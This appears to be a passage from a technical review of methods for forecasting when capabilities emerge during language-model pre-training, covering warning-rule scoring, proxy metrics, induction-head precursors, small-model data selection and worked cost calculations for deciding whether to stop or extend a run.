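When a benchmark score is still flat halfway through a run, the laboratory wants to know whether and when the score will rise before the run ends. Results from models of other sizes give at best a rough estimate of the timing, and runs that differ only in their seed can deviate from it. The laboratory can also check its saved checkpoints for warning signs. These may be in how the model predicts text, or in a precursor, a measurable internal change that comes before the capability appears.

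### Lead time, misses and false alarms

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, proposes scoring warnings the way forecasters score weather predictions. A warning rule can raise at most one alarm during a run. The lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and when the capability appears. A miss is a run in which the capability appears without an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs with an alarm among those in which the capability never appears.

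A warning rule's miss rate, lead time and false-alarm rate have to be reported together. A rule that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would never miss and would have the longest possible lead, but its false-alarm rate would be 100%. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes many failed runs. If a rule raises no alarm in ten failed runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

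A signal can also correctly rank runs by when a skill appears, yet come too late to be a useful warning. Suppose a skill appears at steps 6,000, 6,500 and 7,000 in three runs, and a rule raises alarms at steps 5,950, 6,450 and 6,950. The rank correlation between alarms and onsets is 1, the highest possible value, but each alarm comes only 50 steps ahead, when the change is probably already under way. If every alarm came 1,000 steps earlier, the correlation would be the same, but the lead would be 1,050 steps.

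### Predictions on an expert's solution

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict parts of a correct solution when it is given one. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built their signals on this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a checkpoint a problem followed by a solution written by an expert, who can be a person or a stronger model, and record the checkpoint's prediction at each of the solution's last 1,000 tokens. The test takes very little compute because the checkpoint doesn't generate any text.

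| Measure | What it records at each token |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The negative log of the probability given to the expert's token |
| Top-k accuracy, for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Whether the expert's token is among the k most probable |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability |
| Rank, and one divided by rank | The position of the expert's token in the model's ordering |
| Margin | The highest probability minus the expert token's probability |
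| Wrong-confidence | The highest probability, counted only if the model's first choice is wrong |

They then take a weighted average over the solution:

Φ = Σ (s × m_t × w_t) / Σ w_t

Here m_t is the measure at token t and w_t is that token's weight. The sign s is +1 or −1, chosen so that a higher Φ always means a better model. One weighting treats all tokens equally, and the other seven emphasise certain tokens, such as common ones or those where the model is uncertain. If a model's first choice matches the expert at two of three tokens, its unweighted accuracy is 67%. If the token it missed has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, its weighted accuracy is 20%. Ten measures and eight weightings give 80 proxy metrics.

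The training-time experiment used OLMo 3 7B. For each of ten benchmarks, the team fitted a curve to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into the run. They chose the proxy by fitting candidates to the first half of the early checkpoints and testing them on the second half. The table shows the prediction errors for some of the benchmarks, in percentage points.

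| Benchmark | From a proxy metric | From loss on web text | From compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy's average error is less than half that of either alternative, but it gave the best prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks. Each error comes from a single checkpoint of a single run, so very small values such as 0.1 are partly luck.

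The experiment appears to predict accuracy at the final checkpoint from the proxy's measured value there. A laboratory at step 80,000 would have to forecast that value too. Patel and colleagues tested this kind of forecast separately, on six harder reasoning benchmarks. They fitted a − b × t^(−c), where t is the training step, to checkpoints up to step 350,000, and their forecasts for step 1.3 million missed by an average of 3% of the proxy's range. But they did not forecast accuracy on those benchmarks. The proxy's smooth rise therefore shows that the model is getting closer to the expert, but not when it will start to solve problems.

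The metrics have a clearer use in choosing training data. Patel's team ranked 25 text collections from DataDecide by how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would score on the ten benchmarks. Their best metric was the share of tokens at which the expert's choice was among the model's top five, with extra weight on common tokens. Computed on models with only 4 million parameters, it put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ranking the collections by the small models' own benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The team picked this metric from the 80 after seeing the results, so its accuracy is probably somewhat overstated.

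No single metric worked best everywhere. For ranking 18 finished reasoning models on benchmarks left out of the fit, a weighted combination of all 80 metrics reached a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for one metric alone and 0.36 for loss on web text.

### Learning from earlier runs

A forecaster can learn the shape of accuracy curves from past runs instead of choosing a formula for them. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network called NeuNeu to do this. NeuNeu takes the accuracies of a run's past checkpoints, the compute between them, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It predicts accuracy after a chosen amount of further compute.

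NeuNeu predicts five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. In training, the penalty for the quantile τ is τ(y − q) if the true accuracy y is above the prediction q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. For the 90% quantile, the penalty for a prediction that is too low is thus nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. This pushes the prediction up until only about a tenth of outcomes exceed it.

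NeuNeu was trained on 144 DataDecide runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It then predicted the rest of each new run from the first 20%. The new runs included Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that is only partly a transformer. NeuNeu's average error over 66 tests was 1.99 points. An S-shaped curve fitted from loss to accuracy had an average error of 3.56 points, even though it was given the true future loss. The interval between NeuNeu's 10% and 90% quantiles contained 77.6% of the results, close to the intended 80%. NeuNeu also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve.

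About 90% of the improvement came from using a network and the run's past accuracies, and about 10% came from the token probabilities. Giving the network the average probability instead of the individual ones didn't help. This modestly supports the idea that averaging the loss hides information about skills.

The headline error is less impressive for MMLU, whose 57 subjects count as separate tests among the 66. On these subjects, NeuNeu missed by 2.0 points and the S-shaped curve by 3.6, while always predicting the average accuracy of the training runs would miss by 3.9. A low average error can also hide a complete failure to predict an onset. If accuracy stays at 25% until a run is 90% complete and then jumps to 35%, a forecast of no change misses the jump, yet its average error over the last 80% of the run is only 1.25 points. Hu and colleagues did not report lead times or false alarms,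 so their results don't show whether NeuNeu can predict such a jump in advance.

### Faster tests of the current checkpoint

When testing is slow, a laboratory takes longer to notice that a capability has appeared. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, reduced this delay with a probe, a small network that takes as input the model's internal states while the model processes a question. The probe estimates the chance that the model would answer correctly, without the model having to write an answer. To train the probe, the team sampled eight answers to each practice question from one checkpoint and used the fraction that were correct as the target.

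On OLMo 3 7B, the probe took about 3 minutes per checkpoint, compared with 47 minutes for the ordinary tests. On a later version of the model that writes out long chains of reasoning, the probe was 232 times as fast as the ordinary tests. These figures exclude the time needed to collect answers and train the probe, so it saves time overall only if a laboratory tests many checkpoints.

The team measured the probe's accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a question the model usually gets right higher than one it usually gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval, while a prediction from loss averaged 0.58. A probe trained at step 200,000 still reached 0.75 on the last pre-training checkpoint.

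But ranking questions is easier than estimating how good the model is, because hard questions tend to stay hard. Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its parameters. With the stronger noise, the model's actual score fell 21 points, from 50% to 29%, while the probe's estimate fell only 6 points and the probe's AUROC hardly changed. The probe may understate a sudden improvement in the same way.

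The probe also can't be used to predict a skill the model has never shown. If every sampled answer is wrong, every training target is zero, and the probe has no successes to learn from. Once the model has begun to succeed, the probe makes frequent testing practical.

### Predicting induction heads from the training set-up

Induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text, are the best test case for internal warnings because researchers know how they work. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether a laboratory can date them before a run begins. They fitted this equation to 35 models of 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

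U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps until induction heads start to form, B is the number of sequences in each batch, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Since each step processes B × C tokens, the number of training tokens needed is

N_tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the sequence length reduces steps by 35% and raises tokens by 30%. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986.

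A correlation that high, across such a wide range of set-ups, still allows sizeable errors in single cases. Pythia models train on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the equation predicts that induction heads form after about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe measured five Pythia runs and found almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at 2.1 billion, so the heads formed at least 30% later than predicted.

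The training text determines whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A which had some other token B after it. Reliability, P_B, is the chance that B then follows A again. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

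P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

B must follow again about 37% of the time if such repeats make up 10% of the tokens, and 89% of the time if they make up only 1%. Reliability matters more than frequency, presumably because copying an earlier pattern helps only if the pattern usually holds.

An equation based on the set-up predicts the same timing for every seed, so it can't account for any differences between seeds. Seeds made little difference in the six set-ups that Aoyama's team repeated three times each.

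### An alarm for each seed

Howe tried to predict that remaining variation. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, so the earlier head should form first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the seed. Howe's alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer gave that token at least 10% of its attention. Howe counted the capability as present once copying from context improved the model's predictions by 2 nats at two consecutive tests.

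The capability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. The alarm times had a rank correlation of 0.977 with these onsets, and the median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to onset. An alarm based on training loss, with a threshold that Howe chose in hindsight, had the same correlation, but its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps after onset.

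Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by adding 975 steps to the step at which it went off. He measured the forecast's errors on 15 of the seeds, which gave a window from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. He then applied the rule unchanged to two new set-ups. The failed runs in the last column come from models that could not develop the capability, either because their training text had no repeated passages or because they had only one layer.

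| Test | Onsets inside the window | False alarms in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The other 15 seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| A wider model, with fewer repeated passages | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The window is 300 steps wide, while onsets in the original runs were spread over 1,750 steps. Watching the earlier head therefore removed most of the uncertainty that remained once the set-up was known.

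### The trap language

Whether the rule raised false alarms depended on the language. In the original language, a model gains little from a previous-token head unless passages repeat. Howe therefore designed a second language in which the token before the current one helps to predict the next, so the head is useful even without induction. In ten runs where induction could not develop, the head still formed, and the rule raised a false alarm every time.

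A combined rule fixed this by raising an alarm only if, at the same test, the previous-token head had formed and the model's predictions already showed a slight benefit from copying. The copying signal alone also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs, but the combined rule gave none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did develop induction, the alarms came a median of 1,900 steps before the onsets and in exactly the same order. The general difficulty remains that a component one capability needs may also serve another purpose, in which case its appearance is weak evidence that the capability will follow.

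The fixed delay of 975 steps also did not hold in other training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and onset. Across 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came fairly consistently about 84% of the way to onset. The revised rule predicts onset between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, which was correct for all five runs at a new learning rate.

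This rule is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a window from step 6,105 to step 7,480, which is 1,375 steps wide. That is almost as wide as the spread of onsets in the original 30 runs, so the rule loses most of its advantage over predicting the same onset step for every seed. A laboratory could regain that advantage by measuring the delay between alarm and onset on its own set-up, but that requires several complete runs.

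Howe's other experiments give more reason for caution about changes to the training recipe. They used grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The forecaster that best controlled false alarms had a median warning time of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs. When Howe changed how the networks trained, the warning time fell sharply because the changes disturbed the measurements the forecaster used to rule out false alarms.

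The induction results come from careful work by a single author on two-layer models and artificial languages. There were no false alarms in 33 failed runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 9%. Public checkpoints suggest that larger models also form the previous-token head before they begin copying. In OLMo 2, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens, when copying was still absent. Copying was present at the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion. But these models have only one run per set-up and widely spaced checkpoints, so they can't show whether the head's timing predicts when copying begins in each seed.

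### The geometry of hidden states

A more general precursor would not require knowing which heads a skill uses. Billa looked for one in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For a given task, Billa collected the final layer's states on up to 200 examples and calculated RankMe, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in:

RankMe = exp(−Σ σ_i ln σ_i)

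The σ_i are the singular values, scaled to add up to one. Each measures the strength of the variation in one direction. Two equally strong directions give a RankMe of 2. If one direction has 90% of the total and the other has 10%, RankMe is about 1.4.

In small models trained on symbolic tasks, RankMe fell sharply within roughly the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. For addition, remainders and multiplication, accuracy rose only later, at all six model sizes. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia followed the same sequence on logical deduction. RankMe reached its lowest value at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the checkpoint where the model scored 24%.

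This long lead is weak evidence that RankMe gives a warning, because RankMe fell at about the same time for every task, whether the model learned the task soon afterwards or tens of thousands of steps later. A change that always happens early will precede any skill that appears late. On logical deduction, the pattern would have been a correct alarm for the larger model but a false one for the 410-million-parameter Pythia, which went through the same fall and recovery and finished its run at 4%.

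Billa reports several other failures. Tasks that a model learned quickly showed no precursor, because accuracy rose during the fall itself. The seven easier benchmarks tested on Pythia showed none either. Among the three hard symbolic tasks, RankMe did not predict which the model would learn first. Two measures of the loss surface and the gradients also changed before accuracy did, but they were too noisy to monitor. A third measure changed early enough in only three of eight cases.

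Billa also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the hidden states, and they often succeeded before the model did. In the 85-million-parameter model, a classifier identified 77% of the tokens in a reversed sequence at a checkpoint where the model got no complete sequence right. Some of these gaps arise because the classifiers are scored on individual tokens and the model on complete answers. For addition in the smallest model, the classifier got 75% of tokens right and the model got 43% of complete answers right. With three-digit answers and independent errors, 75% accuracy per digit would give 42% of complete answers, so the classifier may have found nothing that the model couldn't already use. A classifier can also learn part of a task by itself, and Billa notes that some scored well even on untrained models.

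### Capabilities with no known precursor

Howe knew which head to watch because Olsson and colleagues had already identified the parts of an induction circuit. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and the same is true of most benchmarks. A GSM8K problem requires reading, planning and several sums, and no one has found an internal change that reliably comes before a model can combine them. For MMLU, a precursor might only signal that the model is about to learn to answer with letters.

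Existing methods for finding the relevant parts mostly start from a run in which the skill has already appeared. Baherwani's team located the heads behind a skill by comparing the first checkpoint that had it with the one just before. A laboratory could do this in a small model and then watch for similar heads in a larger run, if both models solve the task in the same way. It would also need failed runs to measure false alarms. Howe suggests producing failed runs by removing the training text that a capability depends on. This is simple for repeated passages but hard for general reasoning, because nobody knows which documents teach it. If no model has yet shown a capability, there is no successful run to search for a precursor.

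## Deciding whether to stop, extend or fund a run

Laboratories have to make spending decisions with the evidence they have. They choose the training data before a run, decide whether to continue while some scores are still flat, and set the run's length. Experiments now cost more than the final training runs, according to cost estimates that Lourie and colleagues cite.

### Choosing training data with small models

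The usual way to choose between two collections of text is to train a small model on each and keep the collection whose model scores higher. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this method picks the right one. They prepared 25 collections that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They trained models of 14 sizes on each collection, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. The project used about 820,000 H100 GPU hours.

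The reference ranking orders the collections by how well the 1-billion-parameter models did on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over the seeds. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that smaller models put in the same order, so guessing gives 50%. Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, using roughly 2% of the large model's compute. The 25 collections make 300 pairs, so these models got about 60 wrong. Many of those were presumably close calls, where choosing the worse collection makes little difference to performance. The reference ranking is also uncertain, because the 1-billion-parameter models' scores had a standard deviation across seeds of up to 2 points for some collections.

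Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small models and extrapolating it. None gave better decisions than ranking the collections at one size with the same compute. This is a little surprising, because extrapolation can predict that one collection will overtake another at a larger size, which a ranking at one size can't do. Errors in the fits probably cancelled out this advantage.

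The compute needed for a good decision depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute, while HellaSwag needed far more. On BoolQ, only rankings from partly trained copies of the target models beat guessing.

A soft metric helps most when the small models are still at chance. Using the average probability of the correct answer as the metric gave decision accuracy above 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests with only 0.01% of the target compute, the amount used by a model with about 10 million parameters. Soft metrics that also penalize probability on wrong options did no better than ordinary accuracy at small scale. Near the target size, ordinary accuracy became a better guide than the probability of the correct answer. A laboratory should therefore switch from that probability to ordinary accuracy as its experiments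 approach the target size.

Mathematics was the exception. On GSM8K and Minerva Math, no metric measured on small models predicted which collection would give the 1-billion-parameter model the highest accuracy. A model of that size solves almost none of these problems, so there may have been no real ranking by accuracy to predict. The small models did predict which collection would lead the larger model to assign the highest probability to the correct answers.

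Even when tests on a small model identify the better recipe, they may not accurately predict how much it will help a larger one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the recipe findings from a 1-billion-parameter model carried over to models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. But the gain from the special data mixture used at the end of training was 37.0% for the smallest model and 12.3% for the largest.

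### When the learning rate reverses the ranking

Comparisons of training data usually give every small model the same settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that this can lead to choosing the wrong dataset. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known web collection and on a version with duplicates removed more strictly. The original was better at one common learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one. The laboratory will tune the learning rate for whichever collection it picks, so it needs to know which is best after tuning.

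Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with the effect of a single training step on the validation loss:

ΔL ≈ −η (g_val · g_train) + (η²/2) g_trainᵀ H g_train

η is the learning rate, g_train and g_val are the gradients of the loss on the training and validation text, and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how far training on this text also improves predictions on the validation text. The second term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can outweigh a difference in the first.

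Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. They tested it on 23 collections, tuning a 1-billion-parameter target model separately for each. The rank correlation between the small and large models' validation losses rose above 0.95, though the order may differ on a particular benchmark. *DataDecide* did not tune its large models for each collection, so its 80% may not apply to a laboratory that does.

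Tuning matters less as models grow. In experiments by Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The smallest and cheapest experiments are therefore the easiest to tune badly.

### Signal and noise in a benchmark

A benchmark is useful for these decisions if the differences between models are large compared with the random variation in each score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a number:

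signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score of all the models

noise = standard deviation of one run's last checkpoints / their average score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Suppose models trained on different data collections score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, and scores at the last checkpoints of a run vary around 33% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is the 6-point range divided by the average, or 0.18. The noise is the standard deviation divided by the average, or 0.015, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 12. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the ratio would be 2, and ranking two collections by a single checkpoint from each could easily put them in the wrong order.

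Measuring a benchmark's noise from the last checkpoints of a single run requires no extra training. Heineman and colleagues checked this measure against 20 models with 1 billion parameters, 10 of which differed only in their initial parameters and 10 only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86 for the two groups).

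Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone explained very little. Signal depends only on the two most extreme models, so one very poor collection would raise the ratio without making the good collections easier to tell apart.

The next table compares each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, a soft metric. Bits per byte is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks. The ratios come from models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy measures how well models with 150 million parameters predict the order of those larger models.

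| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva Math | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

Decision accuracy applies the same score to the small and the large models. The big improvement on mathematics in the last column therefore seems to show only that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. *DataDecide* found the same for mathematics, but the result did not extend to accuracy.

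Two other changes helped. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios, instead of all 57, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, probably because some subjects contain many faulty questions. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. It also improved comparisons between two unfinished runs at almost every point in training.

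### How OLMo 3 divided its tests

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built the tests for OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, around these findings. *Olmo 3* describes an easy suite for models below about 1 billion parameters, which measures bits per byte on correct answers, and a main suite that scores larger models in the usual way. To see where each suite was informative, the team tested 25 models from an earlier scaling ladder and 70 released models, covering 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. They dropped BoolQ because models kept switching between answering mostly yes and mostly no. They also kept four benchmarks aside until the release, as a check against tuning the recipe to the tests.

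The team then used the easy suite to choose the data. They trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture. For each task they fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, limiting how often any source could repeat. Their rule of thumb was five models per source, so choosing among 24 web topics would take about 120 models and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 16,000 times as much compute.

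No 30-million-parameter model can do competition mathematics, so the accuracy of such models would have been useless for this purpose. The method assumes that if a mixture makes correct solutions more probable in a tiny model, it will also make a large model better at finding them. *DataDecide* supports that assumption for programming, up to 1 billion parameters, but there is not yet evidence for it in mathematics.

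### What a flat score can hide

A flat score during a run can mislead developers into stopping it, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 200 arithmetic word problems generated by a program from templates. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens each solved seven problems (3.5%).

They then gave each checkpoint the same short course of reinforcement learning on 500 other problems from the same generator. For each problem, the model wrote four answers, and a program gave correct answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The training made answers with above-average rewards more probable. If all four answers were wrong, the rewards did not change the model. The researchers repeated this with four seeds per checkpoint.

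| Pre-training tokens | Score before | Scores after, four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 462 billion | 3.5% | 3.5%, 4.5%, 4.5%, 8.5% |
| 839 billion | 3.5% | 16.5%, 19.5%, 33.5%, 55.0% |
| 1,469 billion | 2.5% | 12.0%, 18.0%, 18.5%, 19.5% |
| 2,098 billion | 1.0% | 19.0%, 74.0%, 79.5%, 79.5% |
| 3,896 billion (end of pre-training) | 2.5% | 61.5%, 87.0%, 89.0%, 90.5% |

The worst run from the 839-billion-token checkpoint beat the best run from the earlier one. From the later checkpoint to the end of pre-training, the score before reinforcement learning stayed between 1% and 9%, while the score after reinforcement learning rose to about 90%. A laboratory that tested only the base model would have seen no progress in 3 trillion tokens, even though the model was becoming much easier to train for the task.

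This doesn't prove that the later checkpoint had a hidden ability to do arithmetic. Mao and colleagues matched the checkpoints only on their most probable answers, and the later one may have been right more often when sampled. Even a small difference would matter, because a model that is right in 1% of samples will produce both right and wrong answers in about 20 of the 500 groups, while one that is right in 3.5% will do so in about 66. The problems also shared templates with the test, so the model may have learned some of the arithmetic during the extra training. But when the researchers rewarded answers at random instead, all eight runs from the 839-billion-token checkpoint finished between 1.5% and 4.0%, so practice at producing answers was evidently not enough.

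A laboratory could test its own unfinished run this way. Each course involves at most 192,000 generated tokens, a negligible number next to pre-training. The laboratory would need several seeds, since one of the four runs from a checkpoint at 1,259 billion tokens ended at 1.5% and another at 72.5%. It would also have to train on the capability it cares about. At 462 billion tokens, the same method barely improved arithmetic but already brought the model to 97.5% on looking up facts in a short text.

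The test is little help in predicting when the base model's own score will rise. In this run, that score stayed low until mid-training, when it reached 13.5% within 5 billion tokens. For a laboratory that plans to post-train its model anyway, the model's response to training is more relevant than its base score.

### Loss as a reason to stop

The loss is a better basis for intervening, because it is predictable enough for a deviation to be informative. If it rises and does not come back down, further training with the same settings is probably wasted. The usual remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate or different batches. A brief spike from which the loss recovers is less serious, but it is still a reason to check the benchmarks, since both outliers among the Pythia runs had had such a spike.

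A loss that falls smoothly but stays above its predicted curve is easier to overlook, and the problem behind it can be expensive. By Besiroglu's constants, a 32-billion-parameter model whose loss is 0.05 above the prediction after 3 trillion tokens has only reached the loss expected after about 0.5 trillion. Something in the data, the settings or the code is then wasting most of the training.

Smaller gaps between actual and predicted loss are ambiguous. The Delphi team's loss forecasts missed by 0.018 on average, and at this stage of the run a gap of that size corresponds to about half the tokens. Whether the gap keeps widening is therefore more informative than its size at one checkpoint. The prediction must also account for a learning rate that is still high, as ZGCM-1's was throughout general pre-training.

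A drop at one checkpoint on a small benchmark is no reason to stop a run, and neither is a flat score on a hard metric while the loss is falling as expected. But the flat score does rule out an early onset of improvement, so the laboratory should revise its estimate of what the run will achieve with its remaining budget.

### A stopping decision in numbers

Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model has trained on 3 trillion tokens and still scores at chance on a capability its developers want. They can afford to train it on 1 trillion more. Pre-training OLMo 3 at this size took about 977,000 processor-hours for 5.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about $360,000 per trillion tokens at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. For illustration, say that continuing would cost $400,000 and that gaining the capability would be worth $1.2 million. The figures in the rest of this example are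 also illustrative.

If p is the probability that onset falls within the remaining budget, continuing is worth p × $1.2 million − $400,000. The break-even probability is one third. Money already spent doesn't enter the calculation.

To get p, the developers need a forecast of the onset and its error. Let F(t) be the forecast probability of onset by t trillion tokens. Since the capability has not appeared by 3 trillion,

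p = (F(4) − F(3)) / (1 − F(3))

Suppose the forecast puts the onset at 3.5 trillion tokens with an error of a factor of 1.5, so about two thirds of such onsets fall between 2.3 and 5.3 trillion. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of onset is 35% by 3 trillion tokens, F(3), and 63% by 4 trillion, F(4). For a run that has reached 3 trillion without an onset, the chance p of one by 4 trillion is therefore 28/65, or 43%.

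| Forecast onset | Error factor | Probability within the budget | Expected gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 trillion tokens | 1.1 | 91% | $700,000 |
| 3.5 trillion | 1.5 | 43% | $110,000 |
| 3.5 trillion | 2 | 28% | −$60,000 |
| 3.5 trillion | 3 | 19% | −$180,000 |
| 6 trillion | 1.5 | 12% | −$260,000 |

The first four rows have the same central forecast, and the choice between continuing and stopping depends only on the error. A forecast without a stated error is therefore little use here, even if its central value is good.

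The bell curve leaves out the possibility that a model of this size never acquires the capability. If the prior chance of that is 20%, p in the second row falls from 43% to 31%, and continuing loses about $30,000. Other benefits can make continuing more attractive. If the extra trillion tokens would also make the model worth $100,000 more in other respects, the third row becomes a gain of about $40,000. When the forecast is this uncertain, small changes in the assumptions reverse the decision.

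Testing first may be worth more than either stopping or continuing immediately. In the third row, the developers should stop, for a gain of zero. Suppose they could first run a cheap test, such as a short course of reinforcement learning. The test is positive in 80% of cases where onset lies within the budget and 20% of cases where it doesn't. A positive result would raise p from 28% to 61%, and continuing would then gain about $330,000. The test would be positive 37% of the time, so it is worth about $120,000, minus the cost of running it. Nobody has measured such error rates for a real pre-training run, and without them developers can't tell whether a positive result should change their decision.

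### How long to keep training

Near the end of a run, the question is usually whether further small gains justify their cost. For a given training budget, loss is lowest at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, often about 20 to 1. Many developers train small models far beyond this point. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. SmolLM2 trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 6,500 per parameter. The smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter.

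Loss per unit of training compute is the wrong measure for these models, because a model also costs money every time someone uses it. Reading or producing a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters. The table compares SmolLM2 with a compute-optimal model that should reach the same loss according to Besiroglu's constants. The estimates are rough, because SmolLM2's training text and its number of tokens per parameter are both well outside the data used to fit those constants.

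| | SmolLM2 | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.7 billion | 8.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 11 trillion | 0.17 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs | 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| Operations per token in use | 3.4 billion | 16.8 billion |

The small model takes 13 times as much compute to train as the larger one but a fifth as much to run, so its total compute is lower once users have processed more than about 8 trillion tokens. It also fits on cheaper hardware, which may matter more for a model meant for phones and laptops.

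Further training lowers the loss by less and less, and the size of the decrease is predictable even far past the compute-optimal point. Gadre and colleagues extrapolated the loss 300-fold, to a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which is 32 times the compute-optimal amount of data. For a model of SmolLM2's size, the loss law predicts that the second half of an 11-trillion-token run lowers the loss by only 0.01.

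A model may still gain a new capability when its loss is barely improving. SmolLM2's score on MMLU with lettered answer choices rose above chance only after training on about 180 times the compute-optimal amount of data. Developers who stopped when the loss curve looked flat would have missed this rise, though it may mostly reflect the model learning to use the answer format.

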